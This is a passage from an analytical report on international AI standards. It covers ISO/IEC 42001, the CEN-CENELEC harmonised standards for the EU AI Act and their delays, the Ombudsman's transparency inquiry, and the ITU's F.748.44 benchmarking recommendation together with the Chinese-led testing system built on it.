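SC 42's best-known documents are about how organisations run themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can check, grouped under the seven clauses described earlier. An organisation decides which of its AI systems and activities to include, and identifies who has an interest in them. Senior managers issue an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it. The organisation then writes down its criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks against them and chooses how to treat those that don't meet them. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

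An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, logging what a system does and giving staff a way to report concerns. An organisation following the standard compares its plans with this list and explains in a written statement which controls it uses and which it leaves out. It must then train people, keep records, run internal audits, report the results to senior managers and correct what went wrong.

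ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, to AI. It contains guidance but no requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it. It advises organisations to consult the people concerned, to set the context and criteria, to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and to keep monitoring and recording them. Its annexes list objectives that AI can endanger, such as fairness and privacy, and sources of risk, such as poor data or a complex environment. They also match each step of risk management to a phase in the life of an AI system.

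Neither document sets a maximum error rate, requires a particular benchmark or minimum score, or rules out building any kind of system. If one hospital applied the lenient criterion from the earlier example and another applied the strict one to the same software, they would reach opposite decisions. Both could still be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, because each wrote down a criterion and followed it.

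This makes the agreement fairly shallow, but a company without an inventory of its AI systems or an internal audit still has to introduce them, which costs money and may reveal risks that nobody had noticed. Singapore has adopted the standard as a national standard and runs an accreditation programme for it. The standard covers how a company manages itself, but EU law also needed standards on the risks that an AI product poses to people's health, safety and rights.

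### How trade law gives a voluntary text weight

Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base compulsory product rules on international standards that suit their aims, including standards that are about to appear. Article 2.5 adds an incentive. If a rule protects health, safety or another listed aim and follows the international standard, other WTO members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless they can show otherwise.

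A dispute about sardines shows how this works. European law reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. A Codex standard allowed sellers to use the name for related species if they added a word such as "Pacific". Peru exported one of those species and complained to the WTO, whose Appellate Body ruled in 2002 that the European Community should have based its law on the Codex standard. Peru had to prove that the standard could achieve Europe's aims, and did. The Appellate Body also accepted that a text can count as an international standard even if the body that wrote it did not adopt it by consensus.

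SC 42's members know that governments may use their texts. ISO/IEC (2025) asks reviewers of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42119-2, a general overview of AI testing, to bear in mind that national regulations may refer to the standard.

However, the obligation is likely to have less effect on AI rules than on food labels. The agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, for which WTO law contains much less about standards. ISO/IEC 23894 also sets no limit on risk, so two governments could both base a law on it and set completely different limits without departing from it. A document on test methods such as 42119-8 could have more effect, since a government that insisted on a different method might have to justify its choice. Even then, enforcement is weak, because the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 and losing governments have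 since been able to block rulings by appealing to it.

### Who leads the work

Americans hold the top posts in SC 42. Diab's term as chair runs until the end of 2027, and ANSI, the American national body, runs the secretariat. Each group within SC 42 has a convenor, who runs the meetings and judges when the group agrees. In the 2025 business plan, seven of the eleven active groups had convenors from European national bodies, three of them from Ireland. Two had convenors from Japan, and the United States and China provided one each.

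According to 付 (2026), *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, an article on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, Sun Wei, an official of the State Administration for Market Regulation, said at a press conference on 24 November 2026 that China leads the development of 29 foundational AI standards and coordinates work on another 49 for particular sectors. A headline in the newspaper 南方都市报, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026), describes China as leading all 78, although Sun said that it coordinates 49 of them.

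In ISO and IEC, leading a project usually means that a national body proposed it and one of its experts became the project leader or editor. The editor writes the text and suggests replies to comments, which gives them real influence, especially early on, before anyone else has written anything. But the editor works under the working group, has no extra vote, and must still persuade other countries to accept the draft. "Coordinating" a project is a vaguer term than leading one. Sun said that 15 Chinese technical bodies were promoting the 49 sector projects, which leaves open who edits them.

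These figures are not enough to work out China's share of the work. SC 42 had 101 published and active documents in September 2025, and 29 would be 29% of that total. But the official count came fourteen months later and covers ISO and IEC generally, so some of the 29 may belong to other committees. The figures also don't show how many of the projects have been published, how many are only technical reports, how much of the original Chinese text survived or whether anyone uses the results. The announcement gave no comparable totals for other countries. The best earlier comparison is a list from October 2020, when SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects. Eight came from the UK, France and Germany, and China, India and Japan had one each. That list left out seven of the eight projects that SC 42 approved at the same meeting, so it probably understates China's position at the time.

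One of those seven projects became ISO/IEC 5259-4, China's favourite example. It sets out a process for managing the quality of training and evaluation data, including how people label it. Fan Kefeng, of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that EU institutions had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing compliance, but he did not name the institutions. Such a reference falls well short of citation in the EU's Official Journal, which would give companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity.

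### Years of drafting, months between models

SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020, a year after an advisory group began preparatory work, and published the standard 38 months later, in December 2023. That is longer than either gap between OpenAI's releases of GPT-3 (mid-2020), GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). Developers also release much stronger models between the numbered ones, so this comparison understates how much models change while a standard is being drafted. A company that replaces its best model every four months would do so nine times during a three-year project.

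Definitions have been slow as well. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a 36-month timetable for an amendment that adds generative AI terms to its vocabulary standard, with a publication target of October 2026.

Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, told the Singapore plenary that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace" (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). ISO and IEC have since tightened their deadlines. On 5 October 2026, a single rulebook replaced the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and the joint committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Under the new rules, a project must reach the approval stage within 36 months.

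A shorter proposal ballot matters much less. Cutting it from 12 weeks to 8 saves one month out of about three years. A full International Standard needs at least 40 weeks of formal voting and comment if each stage takes its normal minimum, but most of the three years goes on writing drafts, answering comments and waiting for the next meeting. Publication adds more time. The eight-week final vote on ISO/IEC 42119-2 ended on 4 August 2025, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025) gives its release date as 3 November, 13 weeks later.

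SC 42 has also responded by training editors, setting up a group on how to write better proposals and asking each working group to plan ahead every year. The plans give some idea of the pace. In 2025 the data group intended to take up data management for AI agents within 12 months, while the group on computing methods put a possible topic on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) five or more years away. The committee also publishes lighter documents, such as technical specifications and reports, which made up four of the eight documents it published between October 2024 and September 2025.

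Committees may cope best with rapid change in AI by writing standards that depend little on any particular technology. Experts began ISO/IEC 42001 before ChatGPT existed, and a company can still apply it to a chatbot because an internal audit works in much the same way whatever the model is. This approach suits management and vocabulary standards better than testing standards. If the 36 months for ISO/IEC 42119-8 run from roughly the end of its proposal vote, the final ballot could come as late as mid-2028. The standard covers only systems that take in text and produce text, while developers already sell systems that use tools, handle images and carry out long tasks. The government AI institutes have published their own guidance on benchmark tests, and the ITU has a benchmarking standard.

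A stricter deadline may also change what the committee writes. In *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-time member of SC 42's sister committee on information security expects the new limits to affect the nature of the standards as well as their planning. For example, a working group that has 36 months and cannot agree on a minimum number of prompts has one more reason to leave the number out, because extending the argument could put the project at risk.

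## European standards for the EU AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write European AI standards. Companies want to use these standards to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, so JTC 21 has less freedom than SC 42, which can leave a hard question out of a standard with little consequence.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and running critical infrastructure. Among other duties, providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and let people oversee the system. The Act describes these duties in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the detail.

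### From request to presumption of conformity

The European Commission formally requested AI standards (M/593) on 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Act was still a proposal then, so the Commission amended the request in 2025 (M/613) to match the final text. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

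Working groups in JTC 21 write the drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings, explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't draft or vote. When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. National bodies then have 12 weeks to vote and send comments, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, published in a newsletter on AI standards. JTC 21's 17 partner and liaison organisations can comment but not vote. The working group then answers the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again on the final text.

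After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act. For AI it uses its own staff, who follow a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The checklist says, for example, that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which article of the Act.

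Providers that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity with the articles it covers, so an authority that thinks they have broken those articles has to prove it. Providers may comply in some other way, but they do not get the presumption. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission has also endorsed, does not give it to signatories either.

### Two meanings of risk

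ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI, was already available when the final Act appeared. The European Commission considered whether the standard could satisfy Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and decided it could not. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that the two texts differ in their understanding of risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

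ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which an organisation largely chooses for itself. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the relevant harms are those to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a program that screens job applications, a use the Act treats as high-risk. Of the 20,000 applications the chain receives each year, about 1,000 come from people who took a long career break, usually to raise children or recover from illness, and 300 of these people are well qualified. The program sends a recruiter 80% of qualified applicants without a break, but only 40% of those with one. If it treated both groups alike, it would send 240 of the 300. It sends 120, so another 120 qualified people a year lose their chance because of the break.

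If the software company looks only at its own objectives, this is a small problem. The supermarket fills its vacancies easily and is happy with the product. The software company puts the chance of a lawsuit at 5% a year and the cost of one at €400,000, so it expects to lose €20,000 a year. Retraining and retesting the program would cost €90,000 a year, so the company accepts the risk.

Under the Act, the company must first consider the harm to the 120 people. They are likely to include many women and people with health problems, so the harm includes discrimination, and it happens every year. The company must eliminate or reduce it through design as far as technically feasible, and the supermarket's satisfaction does not offset it. Conversely, the chance that a competitor will copy the ranking method is a serious risk to the company's objectives but not a risk under the Act.

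The difference is smaller in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also asks organisations to assess how their AI affects people. A company that made fair treatment one of its objectives would probably reach the same conclusion as under the Act, but ISO/IEC 42001 leaves that choice to the company. Fines would also change the first calculation, since they can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). But to include them, the company would need to know what the Act requires, which is what it wanted the standard to explain.

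JTC 21's draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, follows the Act in covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. *AI Risk Management*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, adds that the draft is not for managing "risk faced by organizations". The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level, so one provider could accept ten unfair rejections of applicants a year and another a hundred. This is still a deeper agreement than ISO's, because both providers have to count the rejected applicants. The lack of a specified level may cause trouble later, since the Commission's checklist is meant to rule out arbitrary choices.

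European committees still use ISO and IEC texts where the definition of risk matters less. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging what an AI system does, is a joint project with SC 42, and JTC 21 expects it to support part of the Act's article on record-keeping. A logging standard does not require agreement on whose harm counts. CEN and CENELEC also asked their members whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, but the adopted version would have no legal role under the Act. A company that wants both the international certificate and the Act's presumption of conformity may therefore have to follow two management standards.

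### Missed deadlines and a changed law

JTC 21 had to deliver the standards by August 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, their scope, how detailed the requirements were, and how the standards fitted together. By the deadline, no standard was ready, and none of the European drafts had reached public enquiry.

*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on at their meeting of 14 to 16 October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive each text "for information and final comments". If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a second vote, and JTC 21 would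 deal with the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC hoped to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

Members had good reasons to object. Experts outside the small group could comment on a nearly finished text but had lost much of their chance to help write it. The text might also become a standard, and later gain legal effect, before anyone dealt with a country's request to correct it. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that they had consulted the groups representing consumers, workers and small firms, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

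The draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to go to enquiry under these arrangements, and it failed. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), too few countries voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The shortcut may have made failure more likely, because if a yes vote meant that a country's comments would wait for the next edition, a country that wanted changes soon had a reason to vote no. The result does not show how many countries voted no for this reason and how many disliked the text.

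The editor proposed an answer to every comment, and members met for five days in London in March 2026 to discuss the disputed ones. The draft passed on a second vote, which closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July. The Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Some reports date the citation to 19 October, when the Commission announced it, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) explains.

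EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. Providers that follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17 (law firm Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). The standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, so the provider has to show separately that its data are suitable and its system is accurate.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed many duties for high-risk AI systems. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Duties for systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the delay was meant to leave time for harmonised standards and other support.

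One worry about narrow technical cooperation is that it may replace binding rules. The EU had already adopted binding rules, but it postponed them because the technical work was late. It could have kept the original dates, since providers may comply without a harmonised standard, although that is harder and more expensive. Before the EU had harmonised standards for the cybersecurity of radio equipment, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for costly outside assessors, according to Adam Leon Smith. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

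The postponement also creates an incentive to delay. If lawmakers wait for standards, a company that dislikes the duties benefits when its own experts prolong the drafting. There is no public evidence that anyone in JTC 21 deliberately delayed work, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the committee's minutes are confidential.

### Where the remaining drafts stand

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and had 35 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government. Most of the published documents do not carry a presumption of conformity. The table covers the main drafts that support the Act's high-risk requirements, with dates from that data sheet, the ETUC newsletter and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* (both 2026).

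| Draft | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry opened in May 2026; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026; publication due in January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry opened on 28 May 2026; publication due in May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July 2026 |
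| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026; in development in July |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026; in development in July |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, jointly with SC 42 | Enquiry closed on 10 February 2026; in development in July |

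In February 2026, the second part of the draft standard prEN 18229 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, JTC 21 had divided prEN 18229 into parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Luxembourg's list of major projects included no general draft on accuracy and robustness.

The risk management draft matters most, because a provider needs to know which risks its system poses before it can decide how much testing, logging or human oversight the system needs. JTC 21 finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission for comment. The enquiry began the following May. Finland took comments from 10 May to 9 July, according to the Finnish standards body SFS (2026). Germany published a version in German and English in September and took comments until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). JTC 21 will therefore miss its target of the last quarter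 of 2026 for this standard unless it settles the German comments within weeks.

EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal, including the failed vote. If the risk management draft takes as long, the Commission could cite it around May 2027, about seven months before the high-risk duties begin. At the same pace, a draft that enters enquiry in January 2027 would not be cited until about the end of that year, after the duties have started. The drafts on bias and datasets are most at risk of late citation, since neither had reached enquiry by July 2026 as far as the published lists show. Companies also need time to meet a standard after reading it, so even seven months is not long.

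### Why the standards are late

The deadline was unrealistic from the start. The Commission allowed about 27 months, from May 2023 to August 2025. EN 18286, the first European standard, took about 38 months from the request to publication. SC 42 needed about as long for ISO/IEC 42001 after approving its project plan, so EN 18286 was not slow by the usual pace of standards committees. The experts also spent the first year working from a proposal that could still change, and when the final Act appeared in July 2024, they had 13 months left.

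Smith gives several other reasons: the number and complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies, the difficulty of reaching consensus in a very large and diverse committee, and the novelty of the requirements. Novelty probably matters most. Committees usually write down what good practitioners already do, but some of the Act's requirements had no established practice behind them. For example, there is no accepted way to measure how badly a hiring program damages someone's right to equal treatment. The first standard to get through was the one on quality management, a subject on which standards bodies have decades of experience, which gives this explanation some support.

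Volunteer labour is a weaker explanation by itself, though it makes the other problems worse. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write their standards, most of whom work on their employers' time or their own. The October 2025 group drew on people who were already active, which suggests that JTC 21 was short of experienced drafters. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded fellowship programme, has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts in digital standards, or about €7,800 each. That may pay for travel and some days of work, but not for a full-time editor.

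The legal stakes slowed the work in two ways. The Commission reviews each AI standard in draft before the enquiry, as well as after publication. The enquiry on the risk management draft began about five months after the draft was completed, partly because JTC 21 was also revising its scope. Members also have more reason to dispute wording that can decide whether a product is legal. The quality management draft drew 1,288 comments, and discussing them all in London would have left less than two minutes for each.

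Most of the delay to EN 18286 came while experts were still writing it. Its first enquiry opened two months after JTC 21 was due to deliver finished standards. The disagreement between countries behind the failed vote added less time, since the standard passed less than five months after that enquiry closed.

Smith points out that the EU has also waited for standards on medical devices, machinery and cement, where revising one standard has taken more than ten years. These delays make it less likely that JTC 21 was unusually badly run, and they gave the Commission good reason to plan for a delay.

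### Whether companies should write the details of a law

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees the AI standards. It argued that citizens should be able to see who writes harmonised standards and how, because the standards are part of EU law. It cited the EU Court of Justice's rulings in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which held that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

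The group also argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The Commission replied that the work needs industry's technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. But ETUC, which leads the committee's work on inclusiveness, reports that only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered and that the sample may not be representative. If everyone who did not answer came from industry, these groups' share could be as low as 38%. The "independent" category is also vague, since a consultant may have industry clients, and the complaint wanted those clients named.

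The number of experts is a poor measure of influence. At a CEN-CENELEC seminar in January 2026, ETUC (2026) said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. National bodies cast the votes, and ETUC does not have the 34 experts it would need to argue its case in each of them. The EU funds ETUC and three similar groups, for consumers, the environment and small firms, but ETUC's grant for all its standards work averages €366,000 a year. The groups still have some influence. The small-business group runs the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

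The complaint was stronger on closed drafting. CEN-CENELEC keeps working documents within the participating bodies, and its code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who said what outside the official minutes. The Commission argued that the Court's ruling on access does not apply to drafts, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and member states and the European Parliament can object formally to a standard after citation. The Commission may be right on the law, but the public sees a text only after the main choices have been made. In a 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho,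 pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public should have access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

Access to the texts also costs money. DIN sells the draft on risk management from €173.40, which is little for a large provider but a lot for a citizen who wants to know how a hiring program will assess them. The Greek standards body, however, put the text of prEN 18286 on its website. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards once they are cited and form part of EU law. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, calls for easier public access to standards generally.

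The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports her view that the Commission had kept the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of their work, and was trying to involve more of civil society. She still suggested several ways to open up the process. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicized her request that the Commission act on these suggestions.

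Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. But the Commission pays for part of their work and decides what goes into its requests. CEN and CENELEC must already report every six months on who takes part under the AI request, and the Commission could ask for published minutes in the same way.

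## The ITU's benchmarking standard and the contest over who writes standards

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, adopted a standard for benchmarking AI in less than nine months, with little of the public argument the European drafts attracted. Recommendation F.748.44 describes how to test foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which developers can adapt to many tasks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the standard's backers present it as the first international one of its kind. A Chinese state institute leads the work built on it, and the US government's stated policy is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

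### Approval without a vote

The project began on 19 June 2024, according to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). On 24 January 2025 Study Group 21, the ITU committee on multimedia, gave its "consent", meaning that members at the meeting agreed the draft was ready for approval. ITU had posted that draft only the day before, though regular participants had probably seen earlier versions. Governments and member companies then had four weeks to comment. ITU approved the standard on 16 March, 51 days after consent. That left little time to resolve a dispute, so probably nobody raised a serious objection.

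An ISO draft needs yes votes from national bodies to become a standard. Under the ITU's fast route, a draft can become a recommendation as long as no one objects, even if most of the 194 member states never read it. Companies that belong to the ITU can also comment in their own name, whereas at ISO they work through their country's mirror committee.

Seizo Onoe, who directs the ITU's standardization bureau, wrote in ITU (2025) that "every step forward is determined by consensus decision". That is accurate, but on the fast approval route consensus can simply mean that no one objected. F.748.44's approval is therefore weak evidence that governments agreed with its content.

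A government that pays attention has more power in the ITU than in ISO, because it can on its own take a text off the fast approval route by declaring that the text has policy or regulatory implications. A standard for judging AI models plausibly has such implications, yet F.748.44 stayed on the fast route. By contrast, SC 42's project on testing generative AI was still at the start of the drafting stage a year after members finished voting on the proposal.

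The ITU's public record does not identify the member that proposed F.748.44. It lists four editors without their employers and leaves the space for supporting members blank. The chair of Study Group 21 works for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, according to the programme for the ITU's 2026 summit, but a chair runs meetings and may have had no part in the proposal.

China published its own national standard on testing large models on 28 February 2025, while the ITU text was awaiting approval. *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) groups its metrics into understanding ability and generation ability, which are also the first two abilities in F.748.44. Researchers everywhere use these categories for language models, so the overlap is weak evidence of where the ITU text came from. But it suggests that Chinese laboratories would have to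 change little to follow that text.

### What F.748.44 leaves to the tester

The contents list for ITU's F.748.44 has headings for six things to test: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Testers can score answers automatically or use human judges. According to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, a page about Study Group 21's work, the recommendation also covers multiple-choice questions, subjective questions (those without a single right answer) and levels of difficulty.

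F.748.44 is closer to a guide for building benchmarks than to a benchmark, since none of its headings concerns a pass mark, a fixed list of questions or a formula for combining scores. It appears to let the tester choose the questions, their language and the weight given to each ability.

Suppose two laboratories test the same two models and get identical results, as percentages:

| | Understanding | Generation | Reasoning | Knowledge | Reliability | Robustness |
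|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 88 | 70 | 92 | 85 | 75 |
| Model Y | 84 | 82 | 90 | 80 | 83 | 81 |

If all six abilities count equally, the models tie at 83.3. A laboratory that counts knowledge twice puts X ahead, 84.6 to 82.9, while one that counts reasoning twice puts Y ahead, 84.3 to 81.4. The ITU's summary lists comparability between models as one of the purposes of F.748.44, and the standard would help with that, since both laboratories would at least report the same six abilities. But a buyer who sees only the overall score could choose either model, depending on which laboratory's report they read.

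Study Group 21 has since added related recommendations. F.748.77, approved in December 2025, nine months after the more specific F.748.44, sets out the general workflow for assessing foundation models. Unlike F.748.44, it lists SC 42 and an IEEE committee as bodies to liaise with, according to ITU. *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, explains that assessment tools should give consistent results, disclose their metrics and avoid bias towards particular models. These principles are sensible but do not specify who checks a tool for bias.

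### The testing system launched in Geneva

The UN General Assembly approved by consensus in August 2025 a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly discussion with no power to make rules. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, around the ITU's AI for Good summit. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, told the summit that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker reports. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, argued that international standards were the most practical place to start cooperating. The ITU has an interest in that conclusion because writing standards is a large part of its job, but nobody at the summit seems to have offered a more promising route.

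An international initiative to turn F.748.44 into a shared testing system launched at the same summit. Stokel-Walker writes that its backers describe the system as global public infrastructure for evaluating AI, and that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) leads the effort.

Such a system needs things that F.748.44 does not appear to provide, including test questions, scoring software and computing power to run the models. Whoever supplies these also makes the choices that the recommendation left to the tester. If CAICT gives knowledge double weight, Model X wins everywhere the system is used. CAICT's leadership of the system could therefore matter more than who edited the recommendation.

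The hardest choice may be who gets to see the questions. Developers can train on public questions, which makes the scores less meaningful, but secret questions require everyone to trust the institute that holds them not to show them to a favoured company. A model that would fairly score 70% could score 100% if its developer obtained all the questions in advance. If five institutes in different countries each wrote and kept a fifth of the questions, a leak from one would raise the score only to 76%, and anyone comparing the five parts would notice that the model scored 100% on one and 70% on the others. CAICT could answer much of the suspicion about its role by dividing the questions this way.

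*China calls for closer global AI cooperation at Geneva summit* (Lin, 2026) reports that Chinese teams won gold in all three categories of an AI and space computing contest that the ITU ran with CAICT and China's Zhejiang Lab. The contest drew 258 teams from 36 countries. The Chinese teams may well have been the best, but such results can raise suspicion even without wrongdoing. A foreign company that lost a contract because of a CAICT-run test would want evidence beyond CAICT's own assurance that the result was fair.

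There is no public evidence that a regulator, buyer or laboratory outside China has used F.748.44. The nearest case is a sandbox for AI benchmarking in Central Asia, which two Russian universities are setting up with the RCC, a group of communications agencies from former Soviet states. Its organisers presented the sandbox at an ITU workshop on 10 July 2026, but RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026) does not connect it to F.748.44. Some use could have gone unnoticed, since the ITU keeps many working papers private, including ITU (2026), which records the workshop's outcomes. But governments that rely on a standard usually name it in a tender or a rule.

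### What the author of a test gains

*Cognitive Alignment · Scenario Deepening · Ecological Collaboration* (2026), a paper from the Beijing research institute of the state-owned operator China Telecom, calls AI evaluation an "invisible battlefield" in global technological competition. It argues that evaluation affects who has influence over AI governance because it turns ethical principles and security requirements into measurable indicators.

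The paper also shows how much can depend on the definition of safety. It lists ideological alignment, along with privacy and ethical compliance, among the core requirements that evaluation should cover. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts, of which 300 concern politically sensitive subjects. The chatbot handles 665 of the other 700 well and refuses to answer 270 of the sensitive ones. A laboratory that counts refusals on these subjects as correct and answers as wrong would give the chatbot a safety score of 93.5%. A laboratory that does the reverse would give the same responses a safety score of 69.5%.

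Commercial gains are easier to predict. If a finance ministry seeking a chatbot for taxpayers gives bidders six weeks and asks for a test report under F.748.44, developers that already have a report can bid at once, while the rest must find a laboratory, learn an unfamiliar procedure and perhaps adjust their models. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, told Stokel-Walker that following international standards brings credibility and access to markets and makes a company "more bankable". WTO law could add to the advantage, if its rules on standards apply to online services at all, because a government that required the test could argue that it was following an international standard.

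All of this depends on people using the test. So far, the benchmarks developers use most have come from researchers who did not need a vote to publish them. China Telecom's paper lists MMLU and GPQA, both by researchers at American universities, among the tests developers widely adopted in 2024 and 2025. SESEC (2026), a report by a European standards expert stationed in China, describes a Chinese committee meeting at which Yang Lei explained that China had long taken its testing methods from abroad, along with many of its chips and models. Yang's audience would have seen F.748.44 as a way to stop depending on other countries' tests. In the payoff table for protocols A and B, China's payoff has been 2, and it would like 3.

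### What governments and companies want

Chinese officials present their standards work as benefiting everyone. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, opened a session in Geneva by calling for "openness and inclusiveness". In July 2026 China also sent the UN a position paper on cybersecurity, which calls for a global standard and system for testing how much cybersecurity risk large AI models pose. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the paper also defends each country's right to choose its own AI technologies. The two aims are compatible only if the test is neutral, because a global standard that favoured some models would narrow that choice.

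The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it a goal to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The plan criticises many international efforts for promoting burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The administration would rather other countries adopt American technology, and American standards with it. In July 2026, *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports, a State Department spokesperson warned that partnership with China leads to dependence on its infrastructure and "substandard Chinese technical standards". The spokesperson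 was talking about China's AI diplomacy in general and gave no example of a poor standard.

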